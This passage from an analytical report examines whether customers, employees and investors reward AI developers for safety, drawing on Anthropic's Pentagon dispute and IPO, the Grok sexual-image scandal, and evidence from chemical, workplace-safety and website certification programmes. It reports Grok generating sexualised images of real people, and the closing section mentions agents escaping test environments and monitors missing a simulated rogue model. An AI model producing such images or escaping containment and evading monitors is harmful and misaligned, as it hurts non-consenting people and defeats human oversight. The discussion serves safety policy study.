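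It is unclear whether people responded to safety or to politics. Anthropic's refusal was a real limit on how customers could use its models, and it was costly and easy to understand, but it was not evidence about the company's testing or security. Some of the praise was for defying the government. A scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "applaudable" for a company to stand up for its ethics and its business choices. Others may have downloaded Claude because they disliked Trump, were angry with OpenAI or had only just heard of it.

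In February, Anthropic also published version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which dropped the promise to pause. For anyone worried about catastrophe, this change was at least as important as the Pentagon contract, and it made Anthropic look less careful, yet the company did not visibly lose users. Customers rewarded a public fight over safeguards and apparently ignored a change in a policy document. This comparison is informal, but it is consistent with most customers learning about safety from headlines.

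When Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation, its lawyer told the judge that more than 100 corporate customers had contacted the company to express doubts about continuing as customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports the chief financial officer's estimate that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was asking the court for urgent help, so it had good reason to stress the damage. The customers were presumably worried about their own dealings with the government, and probably few thought Claude had become more dangerous.

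Ramp's figures show no sign that companies abandoned Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Greenberg's *Anthropic Adoption Surges, OpenAI Falters, Amid Military Contract Spat* reports that Anthropic's share rose by 4.9 points in February, to 24.4%. The headline links this rise to the dispute, but the Pentagon cancelled the contract only near the end of the month. April's figures imply a gain of about 6.2 points in March, followed by 3.8 in April, so Anthropic's growth was at most slightly faster in the month after the clash than in the month before. Ramp counts customers regardless of how much they spend, so a few large defence contractors could have left without much effect on its index.

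The case was still in the courts in October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic, but an appeals panel then upheld the designation. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended.

### Grok's image scandal

The Grok episode is a stronger test of whether customers punish bad practice, because the harm was real, well publicised and clearly connected to one product. Grok's share of American chatbot use rose from 14% in December 2025 to 17.8% in January 2026, as the scandal over its sexual images of real people spread, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026).

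The shares Reuters gives for Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini add up to 100%, so they seem to exclude other chatbots. Kantrowitz (2026), who first published the data, gives Grok a share of 15.2% on a broader measure, up from 1.6% a year earlier. He notes that downloads surged just as news of the images broke.

An analyst told Reuters that Grok's growth probably came mainly from promotion on X, Musk's social network, which had put Grok in its navigation bar and bundled it with some subscriptions. That explains the long rise better than the January jump. Some people evidently wanted the images, since in February an xAI executive boasted to staff that the company was generating six billion a month, six times a figure Google had recently given for its own tool.

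Then the numbers fell. Social Media Today cites figures showing more than 20 million downloads of the Grok app in January and about 8.3 million in April, after X had limited some functions to paying users. Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports that Grok fell from second to fifth place among chatbot apps worldwide by daily users over the same months. (Apptopia found strong growth for the first quarter as a whole, which is compatible with a decline that began towards the end of it.)

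Downloads fell after X made the tool harder to misuse, which suggests that part of the demand had been for the misuse itself. Moral disapproval could have taken a few months to affect downloads, but if it were the main cause, they should have fallen most in January, when the story was widely covered. Novelty may also have worn off, and Claude and Gemini were growing quickly. Several of xAI's founders had left too, though few users would have known or cared.

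Trust in xAI fell by 5.5 points in the year to April, even though far more people were using its chatbot. Trust and use can easily diverge when the people harmed aren't customers. Someone who used Grok to undress a classmate in a photo got the image they wanted, and the classmate, who wasn't a customer, couldn't put pressure on xAI by cancelling a subscription. The pressure came instead from public outrage and official investigations, and it only partly worked. X stopped Grok's account on the network from producing such images, but Reuters found in February that the separate chatbot still produced them.

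### Employees

People who work at a developer can see failed tests, arguments about launch dates and how managers treat bad news. They also have bargaining power, because there are few experienced AI researchers and every developer wants them.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. In 2025 SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology careers, reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Safety may have attracted some of them, but so may Anthropic's fast growth and the rapidly rising value of its shares.

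Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining at both companies, went in the opposite direction. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that self-improving AI could become uncontrollable. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, which also reports that he gave up his equity to leave. The same week, Anthropic was aiming for a $2 trillion valuation, according to The Business Index's *Why an Anthropic Researcher's Exit Could Rattle AI's $2 Trillion Bet* (2026).

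Giving up shares at such a moment is a costly signal, so it is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, though he could still be wrong. It is poor evidence for ranking developers, because he objected to a race that all of them are in. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed even though he agreed with Coxon about the danger, so a low resignation rate wouldn't show that the staff feel safe.

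By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports, so he knew what they included and what they left out. His criticism is therefore more informative about self-assessment than most.

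One or two resignations are hard to interpret without knowing how many to expect. Suppose 50 people at Corvale care enough about safety to resign publicly over it. In a year when the company is careful, each has a 2% chance of doing so, and in a year when it is careless, a 10% chance. There will be at least one public resignation in 64% of careful years and in over 99% of careless ones, so a single departure barely distinguishes them. Five or more would happen in 57% of careless years but only about 0.3% of careful ones. (This assumes that people decide separately. In practice one well-publicised resignation may encourage others.)

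Employees know more than the public, but the difference is smaller than it seems. Anthropic has more than 5,000 staff and guarantees its unredacted risk reports to only 200 of them. A researcher who trains models may know little about server security. Most employees also own shares, so criticising the company publicly costs them money and praising it may earn them some. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to employees' criticism of their employer than to their defence of it.

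Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had sometimes struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. Some outside specialists have turned against it altogether. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He didn't say how many, and researchers who disagree have less reason to contact a journalist.

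On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If enough people took his advice, developers would lose staff they badly need, including the people most likely to object to a reckless launch or report it to a regulator. Outsiders might then mistake the lack of complaints for a sign of safety. A boycott of every frontier developer also gives none of them a reason to be safer than the others. Threatening to move to the company with the best safeguards would give them that reason, but it would be no use to someone who thinks even that company is too dangerous.

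### Investors

Investors could reward safety if they expected it to bring in customers or prevent expensive accidents. But PitchBook, which advises investors, didn't give safety a separate score when it assessed Anthropic. It scored the company on revenue quality, capital efficiency, governance, computing power and ability to hold off competitors. Safety might affect the scores for revenue or governance.

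Anthropic seems to have expected investors to be wary of safety spending. Mowshowitz thinks its prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. The prospectus does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and devotes about 94 pages to risks, but a company can disclose a danger, as the law requires, without suggesting that it will give up much profit to avoid it.

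Anthropic's share price is so far little guide to what investors think of safety. The coalition of critics published its attack on the company's safety branding the day before the listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters that day.

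On the second day the shares fell 8.5%, a loss of roughly $150 billion. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, attributes this to a wider retreat from AI companies, and Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) also describes weak enthusiasm for the whole sector. Other AI shares fell too, which is hard to blame on the protest or the critics.

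The delay to Anthropic's next model, announced on 30 November, might have been a better test, since it put safety ahead of speed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $91.88 on 4 December, up 10.98% in a day. That implies a close of about $82.79 the day before, almost exactly the offer price. Investors evidently didn't panic, but it's unclear from these figures whether the delay raised or lowered the price.

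With shares this volatile, the price reaction to a single event would have to be very large to stand out. If the price typically moves 5% in a day, a reaction smaller than about 10% could easily be chance, and 10% of a company worth $1.76 trillion is $176 billion. Researchers usually average over many similar events and subtract the movement of the whole sector, but Anthropic had been listed for only eleven trading days by 4 December. Earlier values came from private deals and prediction markets. Mowshowitz estimates that the prediction-market values fell by about 4% on the third-quarter revenue figures, which at least shows that bad commercial news can move them.

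Even perfectly informed investors would probably also give too little weight to catastrophe, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage next year. The expected harm is $200 billion. Its shareholders can lose only the $2 trillion, so their expected loss is $20 billion, and other people bear the remaining $180 billion. A $50 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be well worth buying for the world as a whole, but it would cost shareholders more than it saved them. Insurance may not close that gap. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such a disaster.

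Even if investors wanted more caution at Anthropic, they would have little power to demand it. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This protects Anthropic's managers from shareholders who want them to slow down as well as from those who want them to hurry. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that business pressure wouldn't set the pace of development. The voting structure makes his promise easier to believe, but it leaves the pace up to him and his co-founders.

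### When warnings reassure some people and frighten others

A developer that talks about danger may gain the trust of specialists but lose everyone else's. Gioino argues that this has happened to Anthropic. In this account, engineers, corporate buyers and investors take Amodei's warnings as a sign of diligence, while the public concludes that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic makes it. Sam Altman said he first took one of the company's television commercials for satire. It showed a burning house, a crowd under facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI.

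She draws a comparison with airlines, which learned to keep hints of danger out of their advertising. By the 1930s they avoided pictures of mountains, night flights and even maintenance work. An airline that boasts about its safety reminds passengers that planes crash, and may hurt its competitors as well as itself.

The argument is plausible, but the polls Gioino cites show only that many people are uneasy about AI, not that Anthropic's warnings caused it. Nearly three-quarters of American adults had no opinion of Anthropic in spring 2026, which limits how much its advertising can have frightened them. However, news coverage of Amodei's warnings also reaches people who couldn't name his company. Amodei blames the unease on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised. A survey could help settle the question by showing the commercial to a random half of its sample,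 then asking everyone about Anthropic and AI in general.

Airlines also needed to talk about safety less, because passengers knew that someone else inspected the planes. Frontier developers mostly inspect their own models, so a developer that stopped mentioning the danger would be asking people to trust it while telling them less. If Amodei is right about the risks, people who become more worried after hearing him are better informed, even if fewer of them buy subscriptions.

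## Evidence from older industries

Frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023. Chemical companies, factories and websites have made safety promises and displayed certificates for much longer. Researchers have compared these promises and certificates with records of pollution, injuries and abuse of customers.

### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

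The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but set no minimum, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short.

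King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so they could compare members' emissions with non-members'. They studied 3,606 plants from about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

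The companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. They then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had joined or left, so this test relied on few cases. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement.

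Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so a typical member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction since joining. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably didn't cause the reduction. Similarly, an AI developer's falling rate of bad behaviour doesn't prove that its framework works if its competitors' models are improving too.

The programme might not have caused the slow improvement either, if companies joined because their pollution was unusually hard to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too, although nothing else had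 changed there.

Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. This is a large effect, given that pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee, put the effect between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. Neither version found the substantial reduction the programme was supposed to bring.

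The programme may have done better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had more, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 for other companies. But after adjusting for the kinds of company that joined, the researchers estimated that membership had cut members' accidents by 69%, from 4.3 per 100 plants to 1.3.

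That estimate is probably too high, because it implies that without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members. Another method, which matched member plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still be a fall of about 30%.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a sensible explanation for why accidents fell but pollution didn't. Preventing accidents reduces a company's insurance and legal costs and often requires little more than managers' attention, and workers support it because it protects them. Cutting pollution can require expensive new equipment and may save the company nothing. Chief executives also had to sign the safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings, and this pressure seems to have been enough when a company already had its own reasons to act.

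### Adding outside auditors

The industry's critics wanted someone other than the companies to check compliance. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other chemical companies. Two years later, campaigners telephoned members' plants to ask for information that the programme required them to share, and only 25% of the plants were willing and able to provide it.

Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the American Chemistry Council's response to the research. The association's spokesman said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005 members had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. The association now advertises these audits in its *Responsible Care Overview* with the line "Don't just take our word for it."

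The audits had no measurable effect on pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification with the change at other plants over the same years, and found no clear difference. This suggests that the programme lacked more than independent audits. The auditors were certifying management practices, and a company with orderly practices can still pollute.

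Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect. This result is less informative because serious accidents are rare, so the audits could have prevented a useful number without the study detecting it. A 20% fall from 180 accidents in one period to 144 in the next would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance, since the difference is 36 and its standard deviation is about √(180 + 144) = 18. At the accident rate in the earlier study, Li and colleagues' whole sample would have contained only about 130 accidents, divided between members and non-members and between the two periods.

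There may also have been less left to improve. A 2014 draft by the same authors, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found that membership itself no longer significantly reduced accidents from 1995 to 2010. The draft suggests that other chemical companies may have caught up.

### Certificates for workplace safety

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing hazards at work, introduced in 1999 and since replaced by ISO 45001. Like the AI management certificate that Anthropic and several cloud providers hold, it required a company to have certain procedures and to have an auditor check them, but it set no limit on injuries.

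The best evidence suggests that safety management certificates do indicate safer workplaces. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined records from some of the world's largest certifiers for 1995 to 2016 with American government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought a certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers then compared changes at certified workplaces with changes at similar uncertified ones, and estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20%.

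Certified workplaces may have fewer injuries both because safer workplaces choose to certify (a selection effect) and because certification makes them safer still (a treatment effect). For example, factories that apply for a certificate might have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, while other factories have 5. If certification then cuts injuries by 20%, certified factories will have 3.2, which is 36% fewer than the others. A customer choosing a supplier can rely on the whole 36% difference. A government that made the certificate compulsory could hope for a 20% reduction at the remaining factories, but would probably get less, because reluctant managers may do the paperwork and little else.

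A Spanish study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), was much less favourable. It used a government survey of 5,147 companies, 1,898 of them certified. Certified companies had fewer minor accidents per 1,000 employees than the others (54, compared with 62) but more fatal ones (0.59, compared with 0.05). Certification was also more common in accident-prone industries such as metalworking and construction, perhaps because companies there had more need to look safe.

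The figure for deaths is alarming, but a few deaths at small firms could account for the difference between certified and uncertified companies. It is an average of each company's own rate, so a single death at a certified company with ten employees would add about 0.05 to it, as much as the entire figure for uncertified companies. The survey also covered only one period, so it can't show whether companies became safer after certification. The American study is better evidence on that question, though the Spanish one suggests that dangerous companies may sometimes be more eager to get certified.

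Two other studies had results consistent with the American one. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety improved after certification at 211 American manufacturers, and improved more where operations were complex and a fault in one part could quickly spread to others. *Enhancing OSH Performance*, a small study of the standard that replaced OHSAS 18001, found lower injury rates at certified organisations. But it compared them only with uncertified organisations, so the difference could be entirely due to safer organisations being more likely to become certified.

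### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Microsoft and eBay had one, and so did Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent and could disguise itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared lists of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that used automated systems to test websites. The systems entered a new email address in each registration form to see how much junk mail followed, and tested downloads for spyware. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman's summary of the work, gives results for more than 500,000 popular sites. According to SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of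 the rest. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites.

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 websites had a seal, Edelman's percentages imply that 54 of those 1,000 and 2,475 of the other 99,000 would be untrustworthy. The seal would therefore appear on about 2.1% of untrustworthy sites and about 1% of trustworthy ones. Most certified sites would still be trustworthy, but a visitor who knew these figures should become slightly more suspicious on seeing the seal.

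This is adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people its maker least wants. Bad drivers have more reason to buy generous car insurance. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that plans to sell its users' email addresses has a lot to gain. High standards would keep such sites out, but TRUSTe largely relied on sites' descriptions of themselves and on complaints from users. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. The sites also paid its fees, so each rejection or revocation cost it money.

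TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful one had to make changes first. Neither fact refutes Edelman's findings, because a certifier can reject many applicants and still approve a bad group if enough bad sites apply. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned privacy, although visitors who saw a "trust" seal probably thought it covered spyware. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping promised annual checks in more than 1,000 cases, and the company settled.

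The seal's success is harder to explain, since customers should eventually learn to ignore a useless certificate. Edelman suggests that some people are naive and others learn slowly. TRUSTe's founders included reputable companies, so its early members may have given the seal a good name that worse sites could later exploit. The same could happen with AI certificates if careful developers get them first. BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did seem to identify better sites, but only to a limited extent.

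### Ratings of good deeds and bad ones

Outside ratings avoid some of these problems because companies don't have to apply. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, tested the best-known ratings, those of the research firm KLD. Investors took them seriously. When KLD dropped Coca-Cola from one of its indexes in 2006, the largest American retirement fund sold more than 50 million of the company's shares.

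KLD gave companies yes-or-no marks for seven environmental "strengths", such as recycling and pollution prevention, and seven "concerns", such as substantial emissions and trouble with regulators. The researchers compared these marks with official records for 588 large American companies between 1991 and 2003. The concerns summarised past performance fairly well, and companies with more of them had slightly more pollution and violations in later years. The strengths didn't accurately predict pollution or violations. KLD could have made better predictions from information that was already public.

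Academics often subtracted the concerns from the strengths to get a single score. A company with three strengths and two concerns would score 1, higher than a company with none of either, which would score 0. But only the concerns predicted anything, and the first company had more of them. The AI Safety Index has a similar weakness when it averages grades for policies with grades for current harms. A developer's record of failures might be a better starting point for predicting its conduct, provided that somebody has looked equally hard for failures at each company.

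Poor ratings may also lead companies to improve. Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Social responsibility do outside ratings affect companies* describes a later paper by Chatterji and Toffel, who studied what happened when KLD began rating more companies. Those that received poor ratings later improved more than others. Some of this improvement could be ordinary recovery after a bad year, as King and Lenox also suspected of the dirtiest chemical companies.

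### What workers say, and the Deepwater Horizon

Employees may notice carelessness before it causes an accident. Researchers survey workers about "safety climate", their impression of how seriously their managers take safety. Michael Christian and colleagues combined many of these studies in a 2009 meta-analysis. The correlation between safety climate and accidents was about −0.39 when answers were averaged across a work group, but only −0.14 for individuals' own answers. Squaring these correlations shows that the survey answers are associated with about 15% of the variation in accidents for groups and 2% for individuals. Averaging presumably helps because it cancels out personal grievances and moods.

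Even the group figure doesn't show that a good climate prevents accidents. Jeremy Beus and colleagues found in a 2010 meta-analysis that past injuries predicted the climate better than the climate predicted future injuries. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt naturally give their managers lower marks. The surveys are still useful, particularly the questions about managers' commitment to safety, which predicted injuries most reliably in that analysis.

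On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that Transocean owned and BP had hired. They came partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident serious enough to keep anyone off work. That evening the well blew out. Eleven people died, and the spill was the largest in the Gulf's history. Transocean later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, by its own statistics.

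The injury record may have been accurate, but it mostly measured how well the crew avoided falls, crushed fingers and similar accidents. A crew can be good at that and still misread the pressure in a well. Seven years without a blowout would have added little evidence that the rig was well run, because blowouts are rare even on badly run rigs.

A survey of the crew a few weeks earlier had been less reassuring. According to the national commission on the spill, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran quote, 46% felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% felt there weren't always enough people to work safely. With hindsight these answers look like a warning, but they would be stronger evidence if crews on rigs that never had a blowout had given clearly better ones.

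### What made a signal informative

Outside audits were not enough by themselves, since they apparently helped with OHSAS 18001 but had no measurable effect on Responsible Care. Both audits covered management practices, but OHSAS 18001 mainly concerned routine injuries to a company's own workers, which are expensive for the company and common enough for managers to learn from. Companies also chose individually to get the OHSAS 18001 certificate, while members of the chemical association had to get the Responsible Care certificate or leave, so having it couldn't distinguish keen members from reluctant ones.

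A penalty for failing probably matters too. The chemical association and TRUSTe removed few companies, and members of both were worse on average than outsiders. The evidence that expulsion helps is indirect, though, because none of these studies compares two otherwise similar programmes of which only one expelled members.

The closest example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear companies. Joseph Rees, who studied it in detail, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The association inspected its members, and it was backed by a government regulator that could close a reactor. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King also puts outside coercion first among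 the features of programmes that work, followed by clear and impartial evaluation.

Researchers also needed independent data on outcomes to learn which signals were reliable. Responsible Care's members could report progress every year, and researchers could tell that they were improving no faster than other companies only because the law required every plant to report its emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

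### How far the lessons carry over to AI

California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but nobody currently collects comparable counts of ordinary failures from every developer, along with how much people use each model. With those counts, researchers could test whether a certificate goes with fewer common harms, such as agents deleting customers' files. They could just about detect a 20% fall from 180 incidents, and large developers may well have far more than that.

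The small number of AI developers makes comparisons harder. Studies of Responsible Care could compare thousands of plants inside and outside the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in industries with few companies, almost all tend to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. The leading AI developers have mostly signed the same commitments.

On the other hand, inspecting a small industry takes little work. METR's study of research at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Doing the same at six developers would take less than four person-years, and an audit ten times as thorough would take fewer than 40. Expelling a developer would be harder. An association of six companies can't easily do without one of them, and the expelled company could go on selling its models. The nuclear association had a regulator to turn to, and its members faced less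 competition than AI developers do.

AI products also change faster than certificates are renewed. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so a three-year certificate, like those of the chemical companies, could outlast a dozen models. Certifying how a developer tests, secures and monitors its models would make more sense, since those procedures change less often. The evidence on OHSAS 18001 suggests this could reduce common harms. But an auditor would have to return whenever the developer released a different kind of product, because procedures designed for a chatbot may be useless for an agent with access to a bank account.

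The contrast between accidents and pollution suggests that voluntary programmes will work best on failures that hurt the developer. An unreliable assistant loses customers, but the victims of a weapon built with a model's help may never have been customers. This pattern may not hold, because the theft of a model would badly hurt its developer, yet companies showed less evidence of protecting models from theft than of keeping any of their other promises to the White House. That could be because they keep their security measures secret.

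With luck, there will never be enough AI catastrophes to compile useful statistics on them. The Deepwater Horizon disaster suggests that statistics on everyday harm are a poor substitute. A developer could halve its chatbot's rate of bad medical advice while its agents were still getting out of test environments. Oil companies now also track warning signs of major accidents, such as small leaks and the number of times an emergency system was activated. AI developers could similarly publish how often an agent got out of a test environment, how long it took to stop, and how often monitors missed a tester who was pretending to be a rogue model. METR's exercise at Anthropic measured something close to the last of these. Such figures would be informative only if a real catastrophe began with the same kinds of failure, and whether it would is a matter of judgement until one happens.
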